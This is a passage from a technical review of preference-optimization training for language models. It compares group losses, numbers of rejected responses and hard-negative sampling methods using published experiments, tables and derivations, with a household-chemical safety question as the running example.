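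These results are compatible because they concern different situations. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal encoder, may not reach it in training, or may have too little data to find it. Their result shows that harm from extra negatives is avoidable in principle, but a developer may still encounter it because all three limits apply to a language model trained for one or two passes over a preference dataset.

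### What a class would be among responses to one prompt

To apply this to preference optimization, we need to decide what counts as a class. We could group responses by what is right or wrong with them. For the bleach question, the classes might be sound warnings, warnings that leave out the rinse, answers that recommend mixing, and answers that dodge the question. A mislabeled reject such as B is then a collision, and coverage means that the rejects include each kind of mistake. With four equally common classes and rejects drawn at random, the factor above is smallest at three or four rejects.

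That number is illustrative, since nobody has counted such classes, but it suggests that the best $K$ for a single prompt is small. Coverage should also help less than in contrastive learning, because other prompts can supply it. For example, a dataset with one reject per prompt can still contain thousands of rejected answers that leave out a safety step.

Developers usually select rejects for their low scores, so collisions, where a reject is a good answer, are less common than they would be with random sampling. But the remaining collisions may do more damage. In a fixed preference dataset, such an answer is a reject every time the model sees it, whereas in the setting that Awasthi and colleagues analyze, every member of a class is sometimes a positive and sometimes a negative.

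Adding rejects should make collisions a bigger problem under softmax than under mean-margin. Suppose that one reject in ten is as good as the chosen response. The chance that a group contains at least one such reject rises from 10% with one reject to 57% with eight, but the expected share of good answers among the rejects stays at 10%. Mean-margin therefore gives good answers about a tenth of the downward push whatever $K$ is, while softmax can put most of the push on a good answer that the model keeps favoring.

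### Recommender experiments with up to 19 rejects

Chen and colleagues trained a recommender with the softmax loss on listening histories from LastFM, a music service, using random items from the catalog as rejects. They tried 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 rejects per prompt, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, and accuracy kept improving as the number rose. They stopped at 15 because of the computation required.

They also compared one rejected response with three on all their datasets. With softmax, going from one to three raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.8% on music, from 63.8% to 66.6% on books and from 49.5% to 52.6% on films. On books, all-pairs with three rejected responses reached 66.3%, so most of that gain came from the extra responses rather than the softmax weighting. On films, all-pairs did not improve on using a single rejected response.

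Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended the LastFM comparison to 19 rejects, using Llama 2 7B. The model had to pick the right item out of 21. These are the shares it got right:

| Rejects per prompt | Mean-margin | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.633 | |
| 15 | 0.585 | |
| 19 | 0.594 | 0.675 |

Performance with the softmax loss kept improving as the number of rejected responses grew, while performance with the mean-margin loss peaked at three and then fell, even though its training loss kept decreasing. With a third loss, MPPO, performance peaked at 0.692 with five rejected responses and fell to 0.665 with 19.

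The first row of the table also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. With one reject, both losses are DPO, yet their scores differ by 0.017. When Hu and colleagues repeated their main MPPO run on different hardware, its score changed by 0.015. The rise in mean-margin from one reject to three is smaller than either difference, so it may be noise. The fall from three to 15 is about three times as large as those differences, so it is less likely to be noise. But LastFM has only 1,220 listening histories, and a tenth of them were used for testing, so even this fall amounts to about six histories.

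### Whether easy rejects drown out hard ones

Hu and colleagues explain the fall by dividing the rejects into two groups. For most rejects, the model already assigns the chosen item a much higher probability, because supervised training before preference optimization taught it to separate random items from good recommendations. A few lie near the boundary, where the model assigns the reject about the same probability as the chosen item, or a higher one. In their measurements, this boundary group grew from 6.3% to 7.6% of rejects during mean-margin training, so the model got slightly worse at the comparisons it most needed to learn. They argue that the easy rejects dominate the gradient and leave too little of it for the hard ones.

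The weights derived in the previous section allow a check on this explanation. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0, one hard reject has −1 and all the others have −3. The downward weight on the hard reject is then:

| Rejects in the group | Softmax | All-pairs | Mean-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Hard reject's share of the total push, with 15 | 35% | 29% | 7% |

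The explanation fits mean-margin well. The hard reject gets only one fifteenth of the push, and the easy rejects also shrink the whole update by pulling the average reward down. Softmax keeps two thirds of the original weight on the hard reject. All-pairs falls in between, because dividing by $K$ makes its weights small but the hard reject keeps nearly the same share as under softmax. The share probably matters more, since common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel changes in the overall size of the gradient.

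Hu and colleagues measure difficulty by model likelihood, but the weights depend on implicit reward. Early in training, even softmax therefore pushes about equally on all the rejected responses, including those that already have very low likelihood under the model.

Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy, DynamicPO. At each step it keeps only the rejects that the model finds more likely than the chosen item. If there are none, it sorts the rejects into three clusters by likelihood and keeps the most likely cluster. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each reject it keeps. On average, it kept 3.4 of 15 rejects. DynamicPO raised the LastFM score from 0.585 to 0.666 with mean-margin, but only from 0.662 to 0.667 with softmax. We would expect this difference if softmax already does most of this selection.

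Selection accounts for nearly all of the gain with mean-margin. Selection alone scored 0.659, while the adjustment to $\beta$ alone scored 0.588. The harm therefore comes from giving all the rejects equal weight, not from having a large pool of them.

### Chat and mathematics experiments with up to eight rejects

Leng and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments for general-purpose assistants. They sampled responses to each prompt from a pool of 16 open models, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top $k$ as chosen and the bottom $k$ as rejected responses. For Olmo 3 7B, they varied $k$ from 1 to 8. The table gives average scores across their benchmarks. In each column, the single-pair row shows DPO at the same $\beta$ as the other rows. The $\beta$ values are high because these losses divide each log-probability by the response's length.

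| Chosen + rejected | Mean-margin ($\beta=15$) | MPO ($\beta=5$) | All-pairs ($\beta=2$) | Softmax ($\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 (DPO) | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 2 + 2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 4 + 4 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 8 + 8 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Four rejected responses give most of the gain. Mean-margin improves the most, partly because its $\beta$ suits large groups and works poorly for single pairs. Softmax drops by 0.9 points at eight rejected responses, which may just be noise. Mislabeled rejected responses could also cause a drop, but filtering out prompts with overlapping scores should have left few of them.

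The number of chosen responses grows along with the number of rejected ones, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the rejected responses. All the runs in the table also included the extra term that raises the probability of the chosen responses, and larger groups gave the model more good examples to learn from through that term. Training on the chosen responses alone scored only 42.7, so the rejected responses clearly matter, but an experiment that kept one chosen response and varied only the rejected ones would be more informative.

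The benefit of groups also varies by model. On Olmo 3.1 32B, every group loss beat DPO on a random pair. On Gemma 3 4B, DPO on a random pair did as well as the best group loss.

### Less noise from averaging over pairs

For all-pairs, Leng and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why groups should help. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the gradient from one random pair in a group, $g_{\text{all}}$ the all-pairs gradient for the same group, and $\mu$ their common average over the data. Then

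$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{pair}} - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{all}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

The left side is the variance of training on random pairs. The last term is the variance from picking one pair arbitrarily, which training on all pairs removes. Since this term cannot be negative, training on all pairs never has higher variance than training on random pairs. This is the closest counterpart to the argument from noise-contrastive estimation, and it requires no assumption about the distribution of responses.

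It also suggests why the gains level off. If rejects are independent draws, the noise from sampling them shrinks roughly as $1/K$. Going from one reject to two removes half of that noise, going to four removes another quarter, and going to eight removes another eighth. The all-pairs gains in the table follow a similar pattern, at 2.1, 1.1 and 0.3 points, but many other explanations would also predict diminishing returns.

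Measurements during training are consistent with this. All-pairs had smaller and steadier gradients than random-pair DPO, though Leng and colleagues caution that the size of a gradient does not directly measure its variance.

However, some of the remaining noise comes from differences between prompts, which extra rejects for the same prompt cannot reduce. A developer could reduce both kinds of noise by putting more prompts in each batch, with one pair from each. So the argument shows that all-pairs is better than a random pair from the same group, but not that extra rejects are the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

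### Groups compared with the best-versus-worst pair

Developers rarely train on random pairs, so the usual best-versus-worst pair is the more useful baseline. Leng and colleagues report it in an appendix:

| Model | Random pair | Best versus worst ($\beta=2$) | Four group losses ($\beta=2$) | Four group losses ($\beta$ tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.8 | 31.7 | 29.6–32.0 | 31.8–32.8 |
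| Olmo 3, 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 49.8–52.0 | 50.9–52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 57.5–59.6 | not tuned |

On the two Olmo models, switching from a random pair to the best-versus-worst pair gives more than half the improvement that the best group loss gives. Leng and colleagues conclude that group losses still do better, but by a smaller margin. This holds for the tuned results on the smaller models, but they tried four values of $\beta$ for the group losses and report the best-versus-worst pair at only one. With $\beta$ at 2 for both, the group losses beat the pair in six of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in five.

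All-pairs has the best results overall, scoring higher than the best-versus-worst pair by 1.5 points on the 7B model and 1.2 on the 32B model. On Gemma, it scores 0.8 points lower at $\beta=2$ and 0.1 higher after tuning. A developer who already uses best-versus-worst pairs can therefore expect to gain about a point from switching to groups, and possibly nothing.

### Sampling more responses without using more rejects

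A best-versus-worst pair contains only one reject, but the developer has to sample and score a whole group of responses to find it. Sampling more responses can therefore improve training even if $K$ stays at one. *DCRM* (2025) tests this with Llama 2 7B Chat by selecting one pair from either five or eight sampled responses. Going from five to eight raised two benchmark scores from 22.4 to 23.4 and from 17.2 to 17.9. The scores were 12.6 and 10.4 before preference training, so most of the improvement was already present with five responses. The suggested reason for the small further gain is that responses from a single model have limited diversity.

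Sampling more responses also makes the best and worst easier to tell apart by reward score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between them is 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and 2.8 with eight. Increasing $k$ when taking the top $k$ and bottom $k$ responses from a fixed pool has the opposite effect, because it adds responses from nearer the middle. Experiments that seem to vary only the number of responses often change their difficulty too.

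In mathematics there is another reason to sample more. If every sampled solution is right, or every one is wrong, the prompt provides no comparison. When the model solves a problem with probability $p$, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of this for $G$ samples as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model's sampled solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, they can't supply a pair of one right and one wrong solution. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the chance of this is 50% with two samples and under 1% with eight. For a problem that it solves one time in ten, the chance is 82% with two samples, 43% with eight and 19% with sixteen. A developer could sample sixteen solutions, keep one right and one wrong, and train on many more hard problems while using only one rejected response for each.

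Leng and colleagues' experiment on mathematics avoids this confusion. Every method sampled eight solutions per problem from the model being trained, so random-pair DPO and the group losses had the same problems available. DPO averaged 45.7, and the group losses scored about one to two points higher, although the groups contained more correct solutions as well as more wrong ones.

### The cost of training on extra rejects

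Training on extra responses takes more computation, even when a developer has already sampled them. In Leng and colleagues' chat experiments, every run took 1,139 training steps regardless of group size, so runs with the largest groups processed eight times as many responses as runs with single pairs. The scores therefore measure the effect of larger groups when prompts are limited but computing power isn't. Whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should use more rejected responses per prompt or more prompts remains untested in these experiments.

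Some evidence on how many rejected responses to use comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, the GRPO objective is a weighted sum of comparisons between every right answer and every wrong one. Choosing GRPO's group size is therefore much like choosing the number of rejected responses.

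*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per prompt on models with 7 billion parameters. The models learned the most from a given amount of data with groups of 32. For a fixed computing budget, small groups worked better when the budget was low and large groups when it was high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the paper "It Takes Two," in which GRPO with two answers per prompt matched or beat GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that the larger group mostly adds redundant pairs.

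GRPO samples new answers as it trains, so a small group is less of a limitation than it would be in a fixed dataset, where the model trains on the same rejected response on every pass. A developer with a fixed dataset could get some of the same benefit by drawing a different rejected response for each prompt on each pass. This would take no more compute than ordinary DPO and, over enough passes, would use every rejected response.

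When people write or judge the responses, the choice of how many rejects to use is narrower. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset in which experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of the pairs. The dataset averages 2.32 rejects per prompt and never has more than five. The Olmo results suggest that using the second and third rejects is worthwhile for data like this.

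### How far the recommender results carry over to open-ended text

The recommender results that follow from the algebra should carry over to other tasks. Mean-margin gives every reject the same weight whether the rejects are song titles or paragraphs, so a few hard rejects among many easy ones will get only a small share of the total weight. The numbers, such as a peak at three rejects or steady gains up to 19, depend much more on the task.

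Recommendation is closer than assistant training to the setting that contrastive learning theory describes. The rejects are drawn at random from a catalog of thousands of items, so it takes many to cover the catalog, and few are items the user wanted. The test also resembles the training, since the model picks one item from a list of 21 after training on lists of up to 20. An assistant can respond with any text, so making 19 bad answers less likely still leaves countless others it could give.

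Leng and colleagues' results confirm that the right number of rejected responses in one setting doesn't carry over to another. In their experiments, mean-margin kept improving up to eight rejected responses, while on LastFM it was already declining at 15. One likely reason is that their groups contained no random catalog items, so the rejected responses varied less in difficulty, and equal weights handle mixed difficulty badly. The extra term on the chosen responses may also have prevented a decline.

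Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DynamicPO's way of finding hard rejects would also need to change. It compares the probabilities of whole responses, which works for short titles but favors short answers in open-ended text. In the bleach example, DynamicPO would count the dangerous reject A as hard and train on it first, because the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the chosen response. That happens to be useful here, but DynamicPO would also prioritize a short, obviously useless reply.

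For models that handle both images and text, *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that performance on three benchmarks peaked at three negatives per example. Using five lowered the score on one of them, HallusionBench, probably because some of the additional negatives were redundant or of poor quality. The gains for Olmo 3 7B began to level off at a similar number, even though the tasks and rejected responses were very different.

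## Finding harder rejected responses

The experiments with larger groups suggest that much of the benefit comes from a few hard rejects. A developer could therefore search for those few and skip the rest, or generate new ones if the group contains none. Contrastive learning has a well-tested method for doing this, and researchers have adapted it to preference optimization in several ways. But choosing different rejects can change which responses the trained model prefers, as well as how quickly it learns.

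### Four measures of difficulty

The methods below measure difficulty by reward score, likelihood under the current model, training loss, or similarity to the chosen response. Similarity can mean overlap in wording or closeness between embeddings (vectors that represent meaning).

The table applies all four to the bleach question at an early point in training, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probabilities are invented. Before training they were −40 for the chosen response, −50 for B, −38 for C and −30 for A.

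| Measure | Chosen | B (good answer) | C (no rinse) | A (recommends mixing) | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | B |
| Log-probability now | −38 | −51 | −37 | −36 | A |
| Words of the chosen response repeated in order | 24 | 8 | 22 | 1 | C |
| DPO loss on the pair | | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.37 | C |

Reject A is very easy by reward score and by similarity, yet the model is more likely to write it than the chosen response. Its loss is the lowest of the three because the loss depends on how much a response's log-probability has changed since training began, and A's has already fallen by 6. A method would therefore train on A first if it ranked rejects by likelihood, but last if it ranked them by loss.

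Similar disagreements occur in real data. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the margin from an outside reward model and the implicit margin on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored model responses. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative outside margin. Even when two reward models were of similar quality, pairs that one separated clearly were often ambiguous under the other.

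With one reject, the implicit reward gap determines the DPO loss, so ranking pairs by either gives the same order. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap. Every gap is zero before training, so the ranking requires a trained model. Deng and colleagues reduce the computation by first training a small model on a small random subset of the data. The gaps from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, which suggests that a small model can stand in for a larger one.

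Similarity takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't indicate which of two responses is better. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which trains a model to pick combinations of strategies for making content more visible in AI-generated answers, therefore uses both similarity and test results. It considers only combinations that performed significantly worse than the chosen one in tests, and picks as the reject the one that differs from the chosen combination in the fewest strategies.

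### Hard-negative sampling in contrastive learning

Robinson and colleagues start from two principles. Negatives should really belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful ones are those that the encoder currently places near it. To follow the second principle, they tilt the sampling distribution towards the anchor:

$$q_\kappa(y \mid x) \propto e^{\kappa\, s(x,y)}\, p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the ordinary distribution of training examples and $s$ is the encoder's similarity score. The constant $\kappa$, which Robinson and colleagues call $\beta$, controls how hard the negatives are. At $\kappa = 0$ the negatives are random. At $\kappa = 2$, a negative whose score is one unit higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be sampled.

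The first principle is harder to follow without labels, because the tilt also favors false negatives. Robinson and colleagues treat the tilted distribution as a mixture of true and false negatives. If a random example has probability $\rho$ of sharing the anchor's class, then

$$q_\kappa = (1-\rho)\, q_\kappa^- + \rho\, q_\kappa^+$$

where $q_\kappa^-$ covers the true negatives and $q_\kappa^+$ the false ones. They estimate the false part from distorted copies of the anchor and subtract it. In practice, nobody has to draw new samples. The method reweights the negatives already in the batch, which takes a couple of extra lines of code.

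As $\kappa$ grows, the loss approaches a worst case in which every negative is the true negative nearest the anchor. Robinson and colleagues prove that, with unlimited negatives, the best encoder for this worst case maps each class to a single point and spaces the points as far apart as possible.

With 510 negatives per example, the method raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, compared with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. On CIFAR-10, a small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Training was also faster on STL10, where the encoder needed 60 passes through the data to match SimCLR's performance after 400. On five of six sentence tasks, the method did at least as well as its baseline.

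Larger values of $\kappa$ did not always give better image encoders. But when Robinson and colleagues used labels to supply true positives, which also improves the estimate of the false negatives, accuracy rose with $\kappa$ and then leveled off. This suggests that false negatives, rather than difficulty itself, had limited accuracy. Preference optimization is less prone to this problem because a judge has compared the responses, although the judge is least reliable when they are close in quality.

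### Sampling by reward score

Hard Preference Sampling, the method in *HPS*, replaces the encoder's similarity score with a reward model's score. If $s_i$ is the score of reject $i$, the method picks that reject with probability

$$q(y_i^-) = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\gamma s_j}}$$

and trains on one sampled reject per prompt at each step. A positive $\gamma$ favors rejects that score nearly as well as the chosen response, while a negative $\gamma$ favors the worst ones. During training, $\gamma$ rises from −5 to 5 in stages.

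Suppose we rescale the judge's scores for the bleach question to 0.9 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.1 for A. At $\gamma = -5$, the method picks A 95% of the time. At $\gamma = 5$, it picks B 62% of the time, C 37% and A 1%. The model would learn to avoid the dangerous answer first and then spend the last part of training mostly on a good answer and a nearly good one.

*HPS* tests this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 100 generated responses added to each prompt. The DPO baseline uses the best and worst responses. The outside score in the table comes from a reward model not used in training.

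| | HH-RLHF: implicit margin | HH-RLHF: outside score | PKU-SafeRLHF: implicit margin | PKU-SafeRLHF: outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 0.425 | | 0.406 |
| DPO | 0.349 | 0.431 | −5.441 | 0.417 |
| DPO with hard sampling | 2.723 | 0.430 | −5.359 | 0.407 |

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison data, the margin rose almost eightfold while the outside score stayed the same. *HPS* interprets the larger margin as stronger rejection of harmful responses. But the margin describes only two given responses, so it doesn't show what the model writes when asked a question. The margin can also grow while likelihood displacement occurs.

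The comparison also favors hard sampling by design. The margin is the gap between the best response and the second best. Hard sampling trains on rejects near the top of the ranking, especially towards the end, whereas the DPO baseline trains only on the worst response. Each method is likely to do best on the kind of pair it trained on. Using more responses per prompt made the difference larger. With 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses, hard sampling gave margins of 0.600, 0.822, 1.645 and 2.723, while the outside score stayed between 0.430 and 0.432.

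The outside reward model may be too insensitive to detect a difference, since ordinary DPO changed its score by only 0.006 on HH-RLHF. Hard sampling did better in other evaluations. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 for hard sampling and 3.82 for DPO. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred the hard-sampling answer in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and the DPO answer in 14%, with the rest tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety questions, it preferred hard sampling by 56% to 11%, even though the outside reward model scored hard sampling lower.

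Even if they did improve, difficulty may not be the reason. Hard sampling trains the model on many different rejects for each prompt, including very easy ones in the first half of training, while the DPO baseline always uses the same one. A fairer test of difficulty would include a run that draws its rejects at random from the same 100 responses. The theoretical argument doesn't establish that difficulty is the reason either. The method maximizes the margin over the hardest reject as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, but in training $\gamma$ only goes from −5 to 5.

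### Sampling by the current model's preferences

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes preference optimization as fitting a probability model to good responses. Fitting such a model requires the gradient of its normalizing constant, which depends on every possible response. Contrastive divergence, an older statistical technique, estimates this gradient from a few samples, which here are the rejected responses. The estimate is best when the model itself gives those responses a high probability, which makes them hard rejects. With one reject drawn from a fixed source, the resulting loss is exactly the DPO loss.

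MC-PO starts with a chosen response and a fixed set of candidates. It computes each candidate's implicit reward under the current model, then samples a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r_\theta(x,y)}$. Because the set is fixed, the model does not have to generate new responses during training, but the sampling probabilities change as the model does.

MC-PO favors candidates that have become more likely relative to the reference model, although Chen, Liu and colleagues describe the selected rejects as those likely under the current model. Before training, the two models are identical, so the choice is random. Later, each candidate's chance of selection equals its share of the downward push under the softmax loss. With the implicit rewards used earlier to compare losses (0 for B, −1 for C and −3 for A), B's share is 71%. MC-PO then applies the DPO loss to the sampled pair, which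 favors hard rejects a second time, so B would receive 83% of the downward push on average.

In the first experiments, the candidates came from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The best response was always the chosen one. The DPO baseline uses a random one as the rejected response. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. For the last model, the candidates were its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

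| Starting model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.1 (6.8) | 30.9 (0.9) | 42.0 (11.9) | 52.8 (2.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 (2.5) | 35.8 (0.3) | 60.3 (2.1) | 63.8 (0.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.2 (1.0) | 66.9 (0.7) | 75.9 (0.8) | 76.7 (0.2) |

MC-PO outperformed DPO in every comparison. The largest gains, on Mistral, are the least certain because the DPO scores for that model varied so much between runs. The gains for the two Llama models range from about one to four points. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the last model gained less on Arena-Hard because its candidates all came from one model and so were less varied.

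Always choosing the candidate with the highest implicit reward worked less well than sampling, and always choosing the lowest gave poor and unstable results. Removing the best-ranked candidates from the set also reduced MC-PO's scores. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) found a similar pattern in recommendation. On a ranking measure from 0 to 1, choosing rejected items at random gave 0.0491, always choosing the most likely item gave 0.0497, and sampling from a pool of the most likely items gave 0.0521. The paper's explanation is that the most likely item is too often something the user would have wanted.

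MC-PO also makes extra rejected responses more useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, going from one rejected response to three raised its win rates on the two benchmarks from 35.8 to 37.4 and from 63.8 to 66.2. When the rejected responses were picked at random, the same change added less than a point on either benchmark. Training on pairs of the chosen response with every rejected response took four times as long as MC-PO and gave lower win rates, 34.2 and 59.6.

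Another experiment shows why the measure of difficulty matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues added a rejected response that copied the chosen one with two tokens swapped, which made it extremely hard by text similarity. When these copies were the only rejected responses, the two win rates fell to 1.1 and 3.2, compared with 23.6 and 50.5 with random rejected responses and 29.0 and 58.1 with MC-PO. The swap made the copy worse, but learning to avoid it taught the model almost nothing about answering questions.

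### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

Sampling can only find hard rejects that are already in the group. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, generate them for mathematics. They first train a reward model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, to write solutions that look right but aren't. Its reward is

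$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, s_{\text{rm}}(y) + \lambda_c\, s_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, wrong answer} \\ \lambda_c\, s_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{invalid format} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score, $s_{\text{cot}}$ is another language model's rating of the reasoning, and the two $\lambda$ constants set their influence. The penalty for an invalid format stops the model from earning rewards by leaving out the answer. Di and colleagues call the results plausible negative samples. They use them as rejects in DPO, with correct solutions from the model they want to improve as the chosen responses.

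These rejected responses are hard to distinguish from correct ones by reward score. In one example, the reward model gave the plausible wrong solution 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contain faulty logic, while plausible ones more often apply a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

These are average scores on seven benchmarks, for models that had already been through reinforcement learning:

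| Model | No further training | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

Training on plausible rejected responses beat training on ordinary ones for every model, but it beat no further training by an average of only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Di and colleagues' summary reports an average gain of 2.03%, which is more than these results support. They also emphasize a rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, but that is about one more problem out of 30. The same model fell from 39.9% to 36.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

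The ablations are clearer evidence that plausibility helps. On Qwen2.5 7B without prior reinforcement learning, plausible rejects raised the average math score from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the reward model's score in the reward, the average fell to 32.3. Without the requirement that the answer be wrong, it fell to 27.0, because correct solutions could then appear as rejects.

### How the rejects change what the model learns

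So far, harder rejects have looked like a way to learn the same thing faster. Whether this is true depends on how the data were made. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $p$ and the rejects come independently from a distribution $q$. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$ that appear together. The dataset marks $a$ as chosen with probability

$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right)$$

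The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly these probabilities, so the implicit reward of each response must equal $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. Writing out the implicit reward and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The same formula holds for the softmax loss with any number of independent rejected responses, because the probability that a response is the chosen one is its ratio $p/q$ divided by the sum of the ratios for all responses in the group. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) gives the corresponding result for InfoNCE. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum.

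Imagine that a model answers the bleach question in three ways: it explains the danger, gives a short warning, or refuses to discuss chemicals. The judge mostly prefers explanations. If the rejects are random draws from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the model learns to match the chosen responses. Now suppose a hard sampler picks rejects that resemble the chosen responses, so it selects more explanations and fewer refusals:

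| Kind of answer | Reference model | Chosen ($p$) | Hard rejects ($q$) | Learned with random rejects | Learned with hard rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the danger | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Short warning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

With hard rejects, the model refuses more often than before training, although only a tenth of the chosen responses are refusals. Refusals are even rarer among the rejects, so training makes them more likely. Explanations are common among the chosen responses but more common among the rejects, so the model gives fewer of them. A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect much stronger. At $\beta = 0.1$, 91% of responses at the optimum are explanations with random rejects, while 99% are refusals with hard ones.

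A more general calculation shows how much tilting is too much. Suppose the chosen distribution is the reference model tilted by a quality score $s$ with strength $\alpha$, so that $p \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\alpha s}$, and the rejects are tilted with strength $\gamma$. Then the optimum is

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(\alpha - \gamma)s/\beta}$$

Random rejected responses have $\gamma = 0$. Harder ones have positive $\gamma$, which weakens what the model learns from the chosen responses, and when $\gamma$ exceeds $\alpha$ the model learns to prefer worse responses. Easier ones have negative $\gamma$, which exaggerates what the model learns from the chosen responses.

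In MC-PO, $q$ changes with the model, which prevents such a reversal. If the candidates are independent draws from the reference model and the method reselects them at every small step, training settles where the implicit reward is half of $\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the three kinds of answer, this gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.14 at $\beta = 1$, about halfway between the reference model and the chosen responses. The reward is halved because both the sampling and the DPO loss favor hard rejects. The experiments differ from this idealized case because the chosen response was always the best of its group.

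Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turn the problem around and ask which rejects would lead DPO to a given target policy. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the answer is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The best rejects are therefore responses that the reference model gives more often than the target would, whether or not they are hard to tell from the chosen ones. In a synthetic test with a known target, DPO trained on these rejects came closer to the target than the other preference losses tried. The formula is difficult to use because the developer does not have the target policy, but it shows that neither maximum contrast nor maximum similarity between chosen and rejected responses is right in general.

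In Di and colleagues' method, one model writes the chosen solutions and another writes the rejected ones, so the data are close to independent draws. The ratio $p/q$ then reflects every difference between the two models, including style. DPO can lower its loss by learning to recognize the second model's writing style instead of its mistakes.

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) document this kind of shortcut in text search. They used both real passages and passages written by a language model as negatives. At first, the model-written passages were closer to the query than the real ones and received at least as much weight in the loss. During training, their weight fell by more than a factor of 1,000 as the search model learned to recognize them by their style. Adding them reduced performance on three of four datasets. The gains reported by Di and colleagues suggest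 that the shortcut did not ruin their training, but having the same model write both the chosen and rejected solutions would be a useful control.

### When harder pairs leave the target unchanged

The result is different if someone selects two responses first and a judge then compares them. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that DPO's optimum then depends only on the reference model and the odds that the judge prefers one response to the other:

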